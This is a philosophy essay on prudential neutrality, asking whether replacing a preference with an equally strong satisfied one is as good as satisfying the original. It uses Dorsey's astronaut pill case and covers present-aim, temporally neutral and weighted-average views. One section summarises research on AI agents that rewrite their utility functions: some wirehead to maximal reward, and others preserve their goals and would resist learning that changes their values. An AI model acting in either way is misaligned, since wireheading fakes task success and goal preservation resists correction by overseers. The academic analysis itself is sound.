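# Whether to judge by present preferences when future preferences can be changed

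## The pill case and the claims that conflict in it

Prudential neutrality is a problem in the philosophy of well-being, the part of ethics that asks what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. One popular answer is that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. She can bring this about by changing the world to match her wants or by changing her wants to match the world. If only the match counts, both ways should be equally good for her, and self-interest should give her no reason to prefer one to the other. Most philosophers who have looked at this result find it hard to believe, but Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change ...*, argues that it is correct.

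Much of the recent discussion starts from an example that the philosopher Dale Dorsey introduced in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018). Faith is a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut. She has the skill and training to be a plausible candidate, and only has to pass a final set of tests. She could take the tests, or she could take a pill that would permanently replace her desire to be an astronaut with a desire to remain a pilot on Earth. Dorsey expects readers to think that Faith ought to take the tests, judging only by her own interest.

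### The terms

The question about Faith is a question of prudence, the standpoint that evaluates a person's acts by how they affect her own well-being. Brown points out in *A Plea for Prudence* that philosophers do not use the word to mean cautiousness. Faith's squadron or the space programme may need her, and that could affect what she ought to do all things considered. But it matters to prudence only insofar as it makes her own life better or worse.

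The preference theory of well-being holds that a life goes better for someone the more her preferences are satisfied, weighted by strength. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) lists "desire satisfactionism", "preferentism" and "the desire theory" among its names. A preference is satisfied, in the technical sense used here, if what the person wants is in fact the case, even if she feels no contentment. It is frustrated if what she wants is not the case, and frustrated preferences make a life go worse.

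Nobody thinks that every passing want matters in this way, so Dorsey uses "preference" as a placeholder for whichever attitude the best version of the theory picks out, whether that is desiring, valuing or ranking one thing above another. That version may well exclude wants that rest on bad information, or wants that a person has purely for her daughter's sake. In the Faith case, we assume that both her present preference and the one the pill would give her are of the sort that counts.

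A person's welfare score is how well off she is, at a time or over a life. On the preference theory, her preferences and whether they are satisfied or frustrated determine this score. Dorsey says that he doesn't need to assume the score is a number, and that a ranking from worse to better would be enough.

Prudential neutrality is the claim that a person has equal prudential reason to satisfy an existing preference and to replace it with an equally strong one that is satisfied.

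### Four claims that cannot all be true

Each of the following looks reasonable when taken alone.

1. How well off Faith is depends on the satisfaction of her preferences, each counted by its strength.
2. Whichever option she takes, she will end up with a satisfied preference of the same strength, and nothing else that bears on her well-being will differ.
3. The strength of her prudential reason for an option equals the welfare score she would have if she took it, so prudence requires the option with the highest score.
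4. She has more prudential reason to become an astronaut, and taking the pill would be a mistake.

The first three claims entail neutrality. Suppose W is Faith's welfare score under an option and R is the strength of her prudential reason to take it. Claims 1 and 2 give W(tests) = W(pill). By claim 3, R = W for any option, so R(tests) = R(pill), which is neutrality. But claim 4 is that R(tests) > R(pill), so at least one of the four claims is false.

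Claim 3 has two parts, and a critic might try to keep only the looser one, that prudence requires choosing an option with the highest score. This doesn't help much, because when two options tie for the highest score, such a rule permits both, so taking the pill is still no mistake.

The claims differ considerably in their support. Claim 2 is mostly stipulated, and Yu (2022) spells out the stipulations in *Hidden Desires*. If Faith sits the tests, she becomes an astronaut and her present desire is met. If she takes the pill, she acquires an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which is met at once because she already is one. For simplicity, Yu also assumes that Faith has no present desire to be a pilot and that the pill completely removes her desire to be an astronaut. The second assumption matters because, if the old desire survived, Faith would spend her life on Earth with a strong frustrated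 preference, and the preference theory could easily provide an objection to the pill.

Claim 3 can seem too obvious to need a defence, because prudence is about a person's own good and so seemingly could not favour an option that does her no more good than the alternative. Heathwood raises almost exactly this point about Faith, and he regards it as an apparent truism that a person has most prudential reason to do whatever is most in her interest. Dorsey agrees that Faith would be equally well off either way, but he rejects claim 3 because he thinks prudential reasons come from particular goods and not from how well off she is overall.

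Claim 4 rests on an intuition about the story that some well-informed people share only in part. Heathwood says he is drawn to it but also drawn in the other direction, since a Faith who took the pill would value being a pilot just as much as the other Faith would value being an astronaut. The intuition is some evidence for claim 4, and much of ethics has no better starting point, but one could still accept neutrality and explain the intuition away.

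### The case in numbers

The table shows where the tie comes from. Each number is invented and represents how much a career is worth to Faith according to the preferences named on the left.

| Judged by | Faith becomes an astronaut | Faith takes the pill and stays a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Her present preferences | 10 | 0 |
| Her preferences after the pill | 0 | 10 |

The zeros express Yu's simplifications, and the two tens express the stipulation that the old and new preferences are equally strong.

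The astronaut's life scores 10 and the pilot's 0 by Faith's present preferences, and the scores are reversed by the preferences the pill would give her. The two lives tie, at 10 each, only if one compares the top left cell with the bottom right, so that each life is valued by the preferences Faith would have while living it.

This comparison follows what Heathwood calls a "concurrentist" theory, on which what is good for a person is getting what she wants while she still wants it. Whether Faith passes the tests or takes the pill, she has years ahead of her in which she wants to be doing just what she is doing. But claim 1 states the preference theory without settling which preferences count, or when. If we scored Faith's whole future by the top row, the tests would get 10 and the pill 0, and claim 2 would be false. Whether that reading is defensible is a large question, but the problem as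 stated uses the concurrentist one.

### Cheap beer and shuffleboard

Richard Arneson had stated the problem earlier, with a different example, in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006). He compares a taste for expensive wine and Olympic-level achievement in sport with a taste for cheap beer and competence at shuffleboard. The modest tastes are far easier to satisfy, so if well-being is preference satisfaction, a person with the grand tastes seems to have no self-interested reason to keep them when he could switch. John Rawls had voiced the suspicion behind this example in 1982, when he complained that anyone who ranks lives by overall satisfaction must be ready to give up any conviction or loyalty for one that would bring more satisfaction.

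Arneson's example may suggest that the preference theory goes wrong because it rewards people for adopting preferences that are easy to satisfy. A simple calculation partly supports this. Suppose the would-be Olympian has a preference of strength 10, an even chance of fulfilling it, and a loss of 10 if he fails. His expected score is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. An equally strong preference for shuffleboard, which he is sure to satisfy, scores 10. In this case, the theory combined with claim 3 is no longer neutral and implies that he should switch.

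Dorsey argues that ease of satisfaction does not cause the problem, and Faith's case is the evidence. If she sits the tests, she becomes an astronaut, and if she takes the pill, she gets what she will then want, so either preference is sure to be satisfied. Neutrality still follows, and none of the claims that entail it involves difficulty or effort. A preference theorist who gave less weight to easily satisfied preferences might improve her answer about shuffleboard, but her answer about Faith would stay the same.

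### Changes that leave the problem standing

Many preference theorists count only the preferences a person would have under better conditions, with full information and no errors of reasoning. On such a view, an idealised Faith might still want to be an astronaut whatever the pill did to the actual one. Dorsey changes the case in two ways to rule this out. In one version, a stronger pill changes Faith's idealised preferences along with her ordinary ones. In the other, Faith meets all the ideal conditions both before and after she takes the pill. The numbers in the table are the same in either version, and Dorsey says that his judgement about the case is too.

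Taking the pill might seem a mistake because it is hard to change what one wants. People who try to stop wanting something often fail, and a failed attempt can leave them worse off than no attempt. If the pill had an 80 per cent chance of working, and failure left Faith with no place on the tests and a frustrated preference of strength 10, its expected score would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, compared with 10 for the tests. Dorsey grants that this kind of uncertainty gives people good reason to avoid trying to change their preferences. But he thinks it bears on what a person ought to do given what she can be sure of, and leaves open what she ought to do given the facts. In his case the pill is sure to work, and taking it could not be easier. If risk were the whole explanation, the sense that Faith would be making a mistake should disappear once one accepts that the pill is sure to work. Dorsey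 thinks it doesn't, though readers may differ in how well they can keep that stipulation in mind while they judge.

One might also give up the claim that preference satisfaction is the only thing that is good for people. Objective theories of well-being hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. But as Heathwood notes, these theories often count desire satisfaction as a good too, and then the problem returns. Let Faith's welfare score be P + G, where P is the contribution of satisfied preferences and G the contribution of everything else. If the two careers contain the same other goods, G is the same for both, and the tie in P makes the total scores tie. If being an astronaut is the greater achievement and adds 2 to G, taking the tests scores 12 and taking the pill scores 10. But a pill that produced a preference of strength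 12 would restore the tie. The extra goods change how strong the new preference must be, but a new satisfied preference can still make up for an old one that Faith has abandoned. Dorsey therefore presents the problem as one for any view on which preference satisfaction is even *a* source of well-being, though for such views it may arise only in a limited range of cases.

### What neutrality is not

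Weakness of will is a failure to do what one judges best, as when a man knows that he should see the dentist but stays at home. Faith's problem arises before any such failure is possible, because it concerns what she should judge best. Even with perfect self-control, she would still have to find out whether prudence favours the tests. She goes wrong in taking the pill only if neutrality is false, and in that case her self-control doesn't excuse her.

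The problem also doesn't come from discounting the future, that is, from giving a satisfaction less weight because it is further off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how discounting can affect someone choosing between a small reward soon and a larger one later. She prefers the larger reward from a distance, but as the small one gets close, its discounted value overtakes that of the larger, and her preference flips. She may plan all her life to save for retirement and spend the money each time. She doesn't choose this change of preference, and it works against her own plans. It also depends on the two rewards arriving at different times, whereas Faith's options need not differ in timing. Suppose that either career would start next year and last equally long, that each year in it is worth 1, and that Faith discounts each further year by a factor d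 below 1. Both careers then come to 1 + d + d² and so on, for the same number of terms, so their totals are equal whatever the value of d.

In ordinary speech, "neither is better" can describe both neutrality and incomparability. Neutrality is an exact tie, in which the options are equally good and the reasons for them equally strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* defines two things as incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and as incomparable when no positive relation of value holds between them. Both conditions rule out an exact tie. The usual test for a tie is to improve one option slightly. In one of Joseph Raz's examples, a person must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one.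 It doesn't seem to be, so the original two were not equal.

The test gives a different result for Faith's options, at least for anyone who accepts the first three claims. Suppose the pill would produce a preference of strength 10.1 instead of 10. The pill then scores 10.1 against 10, so prudence requires her to take it. One could resist by doubting that the strength of a preference Faith has now can be compared with the strength of one she would have only after taking the pill. But that doubt would not show that she should become an astronaut. If the two lives were incomparable, prudence would count no more against the pill than it does in a tie. If they are comparable, even the smallest increase in the strength of the preference the pill would produce makes Faith's decision to sit the tests imprudent.

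## Judging both options by present preferences

When Faith decides about the pill, she has only her present preferences to decide with. The simplest solution is for her to rate every outcome by those preferences, including outcomes in which she would no longer have them. By these preferences, the astronaut's life is worth 10 and the pilot's life 0, so she should sit the tests. She would want the pilot's life once she had it, but that doesn't affect the ratings unless she already cares about what she would want then.

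Two theories lead to this verdict, and they are easy to confuse. One is about what it is rational for Faith to do, and the other about what is good for her.

### What she has reason to do and what is good for her

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit named the theory about rationality the present-aim theory. On this theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve the aims she has when she acts. In the simplest version, her aims are what she wants. Other versions correct her wants for ignorance and muddled thinking, or rule some of them out as irrational. Parfit contrasted the theory with the self-interest theory, on which she has most reason to do what would be best for her over her whole life. The present-aim theory contains no account of what makes Faith's life go well, and its simplest version would favour the tests even if the pill were clearly better for her.

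The theory about what is good for her comes from the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics* he set out the view that a man's future good is "what he would now desire and seek on the whole" if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything he could do. Because of the word "now", this formula measures his whole future by an improved version of the desires he has today, even if his desires later change many times.

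Heathwood applies Sidgwick's formula to the argument for neutrality. The formula gives each of Faith's possible futures a welfare score equal to the strength of her present, fully informed desire for it. Her future as an astronaut scores higher because she now wants it more. If the formula is right, claim 2, that she would be equally well off either way, is false, but claim 3, which ties her reasons to the score, can still be true. Heathwood doesn't adopt the formula himself, but he uses it to argue that Faith's case, which Dorsey had used against claim 3, doesn't refute that claim by itself.

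The formula has the awkward consequence that the same future can get different scores on different days. Suppose Faith takes the pill on Monday. On Sunday, her future as a pilot scores 0. On Tuesday it scores 10, although nothing has turned out differently from what she foresaw. A defender could reply that a future is good for someone only as of a certain date. But then Faith will be right on Tuesday to think that taking the pill was best for her, and it's hard to see why Sunday's score should count for more than Tuesday's. The present-aim theory has less trouble here, because it isn't surprising that a person's reasons depend on when she is acting.

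The verdict also depends on how Faith's desires respond to full information. If she vividly imagined thirty contented years as a pilot, she might come to want them as much as she wants to go into space, in which case Sidgwick's formula would rank the two options equally. The formula favours the tests in Dorsey's version, where Faith is already idealised, but only because that version stipulates what she would want after imagining her options fully.

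### Future preferences as predictions

A person can judge her whole future by her present preferences and still take her future preferences very seriously, because they affect what she will do. Dynamic choice theory, the study of decisions made in a series, makes this precise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the story of Ulysses, who must sail past an island where sirens sing. He can have his crew tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation, or he can sail unbound and choose, once he hears the song, between sailing on and staying on the island forever. Suppose that before the voyage he values getting home unbound at 10, getting home tied up at 8 and life with the sirens at 0. (The numbers are invented.) He knows that the song will make him prefer staying to going home.

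A naive chooser assumes that he can follow any path through the tree, and he sets out on the one he now likes best. A naive Ulysses would sail unbound, planning to get home with a score of 10, and would end up on the island with 0. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the second choice. He predicts that he will want to stay on the island and will do so, so he values sailing unbound at 0 and chooses the mast, which is worth 8. If he thought he had a probability p of resisting the song, sailing unbound would be worth 10p, and he should choose it only if p were above 0.8.

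A resolute chooser makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it. If Ulysses could do this, he would sail unbound and get home with 10. But the encyclopedia entry questions whether the advice makes sense for someone whose attitudes have changed. Once he has heard the song, Ulysses would have to act against everything he then prefers, which seems to conflict with the idea of a preference. If he cares about keeping to his plans, his ranking of the outcomes should already reflect that. Defenders of resolute choice may be thinking of later points in the decision tree where the person is no longer really free to choose by his preferences, but that would be a different problem. They also developed the idea mainly to defend unusual attitudes to risk, and it differs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that Ulysses' case doesn't meet.

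Faith's case fits the same kind of tree if we add that a drug company will pay her to take the pill today. The money is worth 1 to her whichever career she prefers. The tests are tomorrow, and she could still sit them after taking the pill.

| Today | Tomorrow | Rated by her preferences today | Rated by her preferences tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the pill | Sits the tests | 10 | 10 |
| Takes the pill | Sits the tests anyway | 11 | 1 |
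| Takes the pill | Stays a pilot | 1 | 11 |

A naive Faith takes the pill because she plans to keep the money and become an astronaut too, for a total of 11. But by tomorrow she will want to stay a pilot, so she will skip the tests and end up with 1 by today's preferences. A sophisticated Faith foresees this, compares 10 with 1, and refuses the pill.

She used her future preferences to predict what she would do tomorrow, and her present preferences to decide how much she minded. If she had rated each life by the preferences she would have while living it, the pill would have scored 11 against 10, and a payment worth 1 would have been enough for her to give up her ambition. But sophisticated choice doesn't establish that she should rate outcomes by her present preferences. Decision theorists usually assume this, because they are asking what is rational for a person given the attitudes she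 has when she chooses.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what happens when an agent makes the other assumption. It examines whether an artificial agent that can change its own goals would want to. It tests a 2008 argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions share them.

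At each step, their agent acts and then receives information about the world. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history of actions and information, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. Each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can therefore change its future preferences at any step, as if by taking a pill.

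Let u(t) be the utility function the agent has at step t, and h(k) the history up to step k. Everitt and colleagues define three ways of valuing an action at step t, each of which sums over all steps k from t onwards.

- Hedonistic: the expected sum of γ^(k−t) × u(k+1) applied to h(k). The agent rates each stage of the future by the utility function it will have by then.
- Ignorant: the expected sum of γ^(k−t) × u(t) applied to h(k), on the assumption that the agent's current policy will go on choosing its actions. The agent rates the future by its present utility function but overlooks how a modification would change its behaviour.
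- Realistic: the same sum as the ignorant one, except that the modified policy chooses the later actions. The agent rates the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts what its modified self would do.

The realistic agent is therefore a sophisticated chooser, while the hedonistic agent is like a person who judges each life by the preferences she would have while living it.

The paper's example is an agent built to play chess for rewards that discovers a bug letting it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To see how the three valuations differ, suppose that γ is 0.9, that good play brings an average reward of 0.5 per step, and that an agent that no longer cares about chess gets no reward. An endless series of steps worth 0.5 each then has a value of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

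| Type of agent | Keeps its utility function | Sets its utility to 1 for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because its future self will rate everything at the maximum, which gives a total discounted value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it wrongly expects to keep playing well. The realistic agent realizes that if it made the change, it would make one more good move and then stop trying, so it keeps its utility function.

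Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each case. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy. For an ignorant agent, self-modification doesn't affect the value of an action, so the agent may modify itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will still choose actions that are best by its original utility function. Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent won't modify its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The newer theorem for realistic agents holds however the agent chooses between equally good options.

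The proofs assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, which exaggerates its powers, and that nobody else can change its utility function. They also assume that its beliefs and utility functions are "modification-independent", meaning that the information it receives can't depend on what it wants, and that it can't like or dislike being modified as such. The result for realistic agents covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to, and it doesn't rule out other ways of cheating, such as tampering with the chess program so that it gives rewards for lost games.

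The theorems show that an agent that values each future by the preferences it will have then, and can choose those preferences freely, will choose the ones that are easiest to satisfy. This is an extreme form of Arneson's worry about shuffleboard. But the theorems don't show that Faith ought to be a realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, and they acknowledge that this makes the success of realistic agents nearly a tautology. That measure makes sense for an engineer who built the agent to win at chess, but the dispute in Faith's case is over whether to judge outcomes by her original preferences.

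The realistic agent also has a drawback. If its designers meant its utility function to improve as it learned, it would prefer to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn, since learning would lead it away from what it values now. A person who judged everything by her present tastes would have a similar reason to avoid any book or friend likely to change them, unless she already wanted her tastes to improve.

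### MacIntosh on acquiring new values

In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2001) argues that a person's present desires determine which new values she may rationally acquire, as well as how she ranks outcomes. He starts from the idea that to prefer something is to have a reason to do whatever makes it more likely. Keeping or changing a preference can itself affect how likely the preferred thing is, so she can have a reason to do one or the other. She must do whichever would do more to bring about what she wants, and may do either if it makes no difference.

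In the ordinary case the test favours keeping the preference. Faith's desire to be an astronaut will lead her to take the tests, and without it she would not become one, so judged by that desire she should refuse the pill. MacIntosh's test also permits some changes. He imagines someone who preferred collecting peaches until peaches became extinct. Since this person cannot bring peaches back, he does not betray that preference by taking up philosophy instead. Similarly, if Faith had permanently failed the tests, she would be free to take the pill. But on this theory, the prospect of avoiding a lifetime of frustration would give her a reason to take it only if she already cared about avoiding that frustration.

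In MacIntosh's more surprising cases, a person can have reason to change his present preferences, judging by those same preferences, because other people respond to what he wants. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming modification-independence. In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), MacIntosh describes a man who owns many marbles and a neighbour who wants as many of them as possible. Tired of guarding them, the owner offers the neighbour 5 marbles if he comes to want exactly 5, and none otherwise. The neighbour now prefers 5 marbles to none, so by his present preference he should change what he wants.

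This argument depends on the claim that reasons come from desires, which many philosophers reject. It also assumes that people have more control over their desires than they usually do. MacIntosh suggests that a rational person's preferences would change automatically once she saw that the change would help bring about what she wants. But he thinks it is enough for his purposes if she could change them through hypnosis, conditioning or a pill.

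### A want one abhors

Rating options by present preferences is most convincing when a change would make someone want what he now abhors. Suppose a man is horrified by the thought of a drunken life. He can keep his sober life, which he wants with a strength of 8, or take a pill that will give him a craving for drink with a strength of 10, along with a lifetime's supply and no risk to his health. If each life is rated by the preferences he would have in it, the drunken life scores 10 and the sober one 8, and given claim 3 he would be imprudent to refuse the pill. By his present preferences, the drunken life scores well below zero. Most people would probably agree with him that he should refuse.

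But judging by present preferences would also require him to refuse a change for the better. Suppose he was brought up to abhor music, and the pill would give him a lifelong love of it. The numbers could be the same, and he would again have to refuse, unless learning all about a musical life would change his mind beforehand. Perhaps we object to the pill in the first case because we share his opinion of drunkenness. If so, the example supports the view that some things are bad for people whatever they want, and gives less support to judging by present preferences.

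MacIntosh's second marbles case reverses the test. The owner will now give the neighbour 5 marbles only if the neighbour comes to *hate* marbles, and will then force him to take them. The neighbour currently wants as many marbles as possible. He gets none if he refuses to change, but if he changes he gets 5 and wishes he had none. MacIntosh accepts that the neighbour should change, because 5 is better than 0 by the only preferences he has when he decides. His later frustration doesn't count, since he doesn't now care about it.

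This may be defensible as a claim about rationality if the neighbour cares only about how many marbles he has. But it's a very odd thing to recommend to him for his own good, because he would give up a harmless wish in order to spend his life with things he hates.

### A change that no choice can prevent

Faith can avoid the pilot's preferences by refusing the pill, but some preferences will change whatever a person does. MacIntosh describes someone who now wants to spend all his money on films but knows that at fifty he will wish he had saved it for a house. Suppose the films are worth 3 to him now and the house nothing, while from fifty the house will be worth 10 and the films nothing. If he rates both plans by his present preferences, he should spend the money on films.

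In his 2001 paper, MacIntosh considers a value that a person will acquire through biological maturing, whether or not he wants it. MacIntosh holds that the person should serve his present value while he has it and the new value once he acquires it, and that he is never bound by both. Until then, the future value can matter to him in three ways. He may already want his future self's desires to be satisfied. Satisfying a later desire may be a means to something he wants now, as when someone who plans to write this evening buys food because hunger would interrupt him. The later desire may also affect what he can achieve. MacIntosh describes someone who most wants a demanding career but foresees that a longing for children will probably ruin it. He holds that she should train for a less demanding career, because she now ranks that above ending up in temporary jobs.

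In the third case, the future desire, like the sirens' song, is something to plan around, and MacIntosh compares it to a force of nature. But if the film-goer doesn't care about his later self and none of his present projects depends on the house, MacIntosh's theory gives him no reason to save. Sidgwick's formula might give him one, because he would have to imagine being fifty and without a house, and that might move him. If it didn't, the house would not be part of his future good, even though he will want it for the rest of his life.

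### Nagel's case for future reasons

The film-goer illustrates an objection from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). According to MacIntosh, Nagel found three absurd consequences in the view that only present desires give reasons. A person could have reason to prepare for something he knows he will later have reason not to do. He could have no reason to prepare for something he knows he will want. And he could have reason to do now what he expects to have reason to undo. Nagel thought that someone who reasons this way treats his future self as less real than his present one. He held that reasons are timeless, so if the house will be worth having when the man is fifty, the man already has a reason to save for it.

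MacIntosh makes two replies. In the 1993 paper, he argues that nobody could choose by present and future preferences together. The film-goer ranks films above the house now but will rank the house above films later, and someone who held both rankings at once would have no basis for choice. This isn't convincing, because a person who counts both sets of preferences can weigh them against each other and arrive at a single ranking, just as he does when he has conflicting wishes about how to spend an afternoon.

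MacIntosh later replies that Nagel's timeless reasons can undermine themselves. In an example he takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a national leader wants to minimize deaths and can deter a nuclear attack only by forming a sincere desire to retaliate. Retaliation would be pointless slaughter. If good outcomes give timeless reasons, the leader has a reason to form this desire, because forming it will probably save lives, but also a reason to reject it, because it is a desire for something terrible. MacIntosh concludes that a theory of timeless reasons has contradictory implications about which desires to have, and that a person's reasons must therefore be able to change over time.

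MacIntosh admits that most philosophers would say the leader has good reason to acquire an irrational desire, and would see no contradiction in that. He thinks this answer fails for anyone who, like Nagel, also requires people to have the desires that good actions need. But even if he is right, the film-goer's problem remains. Reasons can change when someone has to change his desires, but this doesn't show that a desire he knows he will have at fifty gives him no reason to save at twenty-five.

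Dorsey regards the appeal to present preferences as worse than the problem it is meant to solve. It would preserve the verdict about the pill, but it would also let people neglect their own futures. Heathwood at first took Dorsey to hold that Faith's reasons depend only on her prudential ordering at the time of action, that is, on the ranking of what would then be good for her. That view would have produced the verdict Dorsey wanted, but Dorsey holds that Faith's orderings at other times, including past ones, affect her reasons just as much.

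A present-aim theorist can reply that Nagel and Dorsey are asking too much of the theory. It concerns what it is rational to do, and a rational act may still be imprudent. The film-goer could then be rational, because he does what best serves his aims, but imprudent, because his life as a whole goes worse. Phillip Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) gives some support to this distinction. He applies the concept of prudence first to a person's life as a whole and only derivatively to the acts in it, so what the person wants when he acts has no special role.

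People seem to pursue aims that have little to do with their own good. MacIntosh mentions life insurance, which a parent buys so that the family will have money after his death. The parent will no longer want anything by the time they receive it. What he wants now easily explains why buying the policy is rational, but it's much harder to explain how the payment could make his own life better.

But separating rationality from prudence gives up the original claim about Faith, which was about her own interest. If the present-aim theory explains why the pill seems a mistake, it does so by implying that taking the pill would be irrational for someone who wants to go into space. Claim 4, which says that taking it would be imprudent, could still be false, and prudential neutrality could still be true.

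Anyone defending claim 4 itself needs an account of prudence on which the film-goer has a reason to save for a house he doesn't yet want. Such an account must give some weight to future preferences, and if Faith takes the pill, she will have a future preference to be a pilot.

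## Giving weight to past and future preferences as well

If the film-goer's later preferences count as much as his present ones, he has a good reason to save, because the house will be worth more to him than the films are now. This comparison assumes temporal neutrality, the principle that the timing of a benefit or preference within a life does not in itself affect its weight.

Sidgwick is the classic source for the principle, although his formula for a person's good relied heavily on what that person would desire "now". Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, quotes his claim that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". The words "as such" still allow a good deal of unequal treatment. A person may prefer a present good because it is more certain, or save money for a time when she will get more out of it. Brink adds that she may even think a life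 that improves is better than one with the same goods in the opposite order. If so, she would try to have her successes late, but only because she thought they would add more to her life then.

### The argument from compensation

The usual defence of temporal neutrality is that the person who makes a sacrifice now is the person who benefits later. If a government makes one citizen worse off to benefit another, the first gets nothing in return unless someone compensates her. Rawls and Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism on these grounds. But someone who puts up with an afternoon at the dentist keeps her own teeth. Brink thinks this explains why prudence can be partial to one person but impartial between different times in her life.

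Sidgwick saw that a critic might object that if an egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, he should also have to explain why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. Parfit later pressed the same point, arguing that a person's present and future selves are different parts of that person, and that the present self makes the sacrifice.

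Brink replies that a momentary self doesn't last long enough to act or to be compensated for a sacrifice. Longer stretches of a life overlap in countless ways, so there would be no definite answer about which stretch had made the sacrifice. He concludes that the agent is the whole person, and that her present self represents her much as officials represent a nation.

I find nothing in this that helps with Faith, however.

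The argument works well for looking after your teeth and saving money, where you can recognise in advance that you will benefit later. But if Faith gives up space, the later benefit is a career she doesn't now want.

### Which future preferences to count

Brink accepts that temporal neutrality is harder to defend when a person's ideals change. He discusses Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who is due to inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. The nobleman expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Temporal neutrality seems to require him to moderate his plans for the sake of a later self whose values he despises.

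When such a conflict is unavoidable and both sets of ideals are worthwhile, Brink recommends compromise. An athlete might train a little less hard to protect the health and education she will need for the career she will want afterwards. If no compromise is possible, he thinks she could toss a coin.

But he doubts that many conflicts are unavoidable. A radical young socialist is probably not bound to become a complacent landowner, because his choices now will shape what he later values. If his present ideals are worthwhile, he can act on them, keep them, and avoid the conflict.

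This seems to allow Faith to sit the tests and go on wanting to be an astronaut. But taking the pill would also ensure that all her later preferences are satisfied. Only her present preference would then go unsatisfied, and temporal neutrality doesn't settle whether a preference about one's later life still counts once one has lost it. Brink's condition that the ideals be worthwhile doesn't help either, since being a pilot is as worthwhile an ambition as being an astronaut.

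The film-goer will want the house at fifty whatever he does, so it's clear which later preference he should weigh, but what Faith will want at fifty depends on the pill. One could score each option by the later preferences she would have if she chose it, which makes the later years of both lives worth 10. One could count only the later preferences she will have either way, but there are none, which leaves her present preference for the tests. Or one could score each option by both possible sets of later preferences, so that each career is worth 10 to one possible later Faith and nothing to the other. All three methods are temporally neutral. Temporal neutrality settles how much a future preference weighs, but a person whose choice determines her future preferences also needs to know which of them to count.

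### Pettigrew's weighted average

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a group of selves, one for each time in the person's life, who may value different things. He argues that when one of these selves makes a decision, she should combine the utilities of the whole group, much as a committee might combine its members' opinions.

To apply the method, the person lists the possible states of the world. Each state s includes the utility function she has at every time in it. Let u(s,i) be the utility that her self at time i in state s assigns to how things turn out in that state, and let α(s,i) be the weight she gives to that self. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 within each state. Then

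U(s) = α(s,1) × u(s,1) + α(s,2) × u(s,2) + … + α(s,n) × u(s,n)

and the value of an option is the sum, over all states, of U(s) multiplied by the probability of s if she takes the option. The probabilities are her present ones, because Pettigrew thinks that reasonable present beliefs already take proper account of what she believes at other times.

His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and would value that job at 10. If she went into conservation, her values would stay as they are. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight α and her future self weight 1 − α, the police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job is worth 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

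These sums make sense only if all the selves measure value on the same scale. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. Faith's old and new preferences can be compared because they are stipulated to be equally strong, but in real cases somebody has to defend the comparison.

### Why an average

Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a group's view should not differ more than necessary from its members' views. Suppose we represent each self's utilities as a point in space and measure disagreement by the straight-line distance between points. Then there is an alternative closer to every member's view whenever the proposed group view is not a weighted average of those views, and only then.

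Faith's numbers illustrate the theorem. Her present self values the astronaut's career at 10 and the other at 0, or (10, 0), and the self she would become after the pill values them at (0, 10). The simple average, (5, 5), is about 7.1 from each of these valuations, while a joint view of (10, 10) would be 10 from each.

The argument depends heavily on the choice of straight-line distance, which Pettigrew derives from five conditions. One of them says that if two people rank two options in the same order and one person swaps her utilities for those options, she must end up further from the other person. Pettigrew also concedes that no method of combining opinions has every feature that theorists have wanted, so he has to defend averaging for lacking some of them.

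A further difficulty is that the result can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, he values adopting a girl called Sophie at 2 and not adopting her at 1, and will do so at every later time. Adoption is clearly better on this description. But suppose he treats adopting an introverted Sophie and adopting an extroverted Sophie as separate outcomes, and that his values will shift as he learns which she is. With equal weights for each time, the value of adopting her drops to 0. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes finely enough to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. Faith is sure what the pill will do and learns nothing on the way, so her case doesn't raise this problem.

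### The pill with weights

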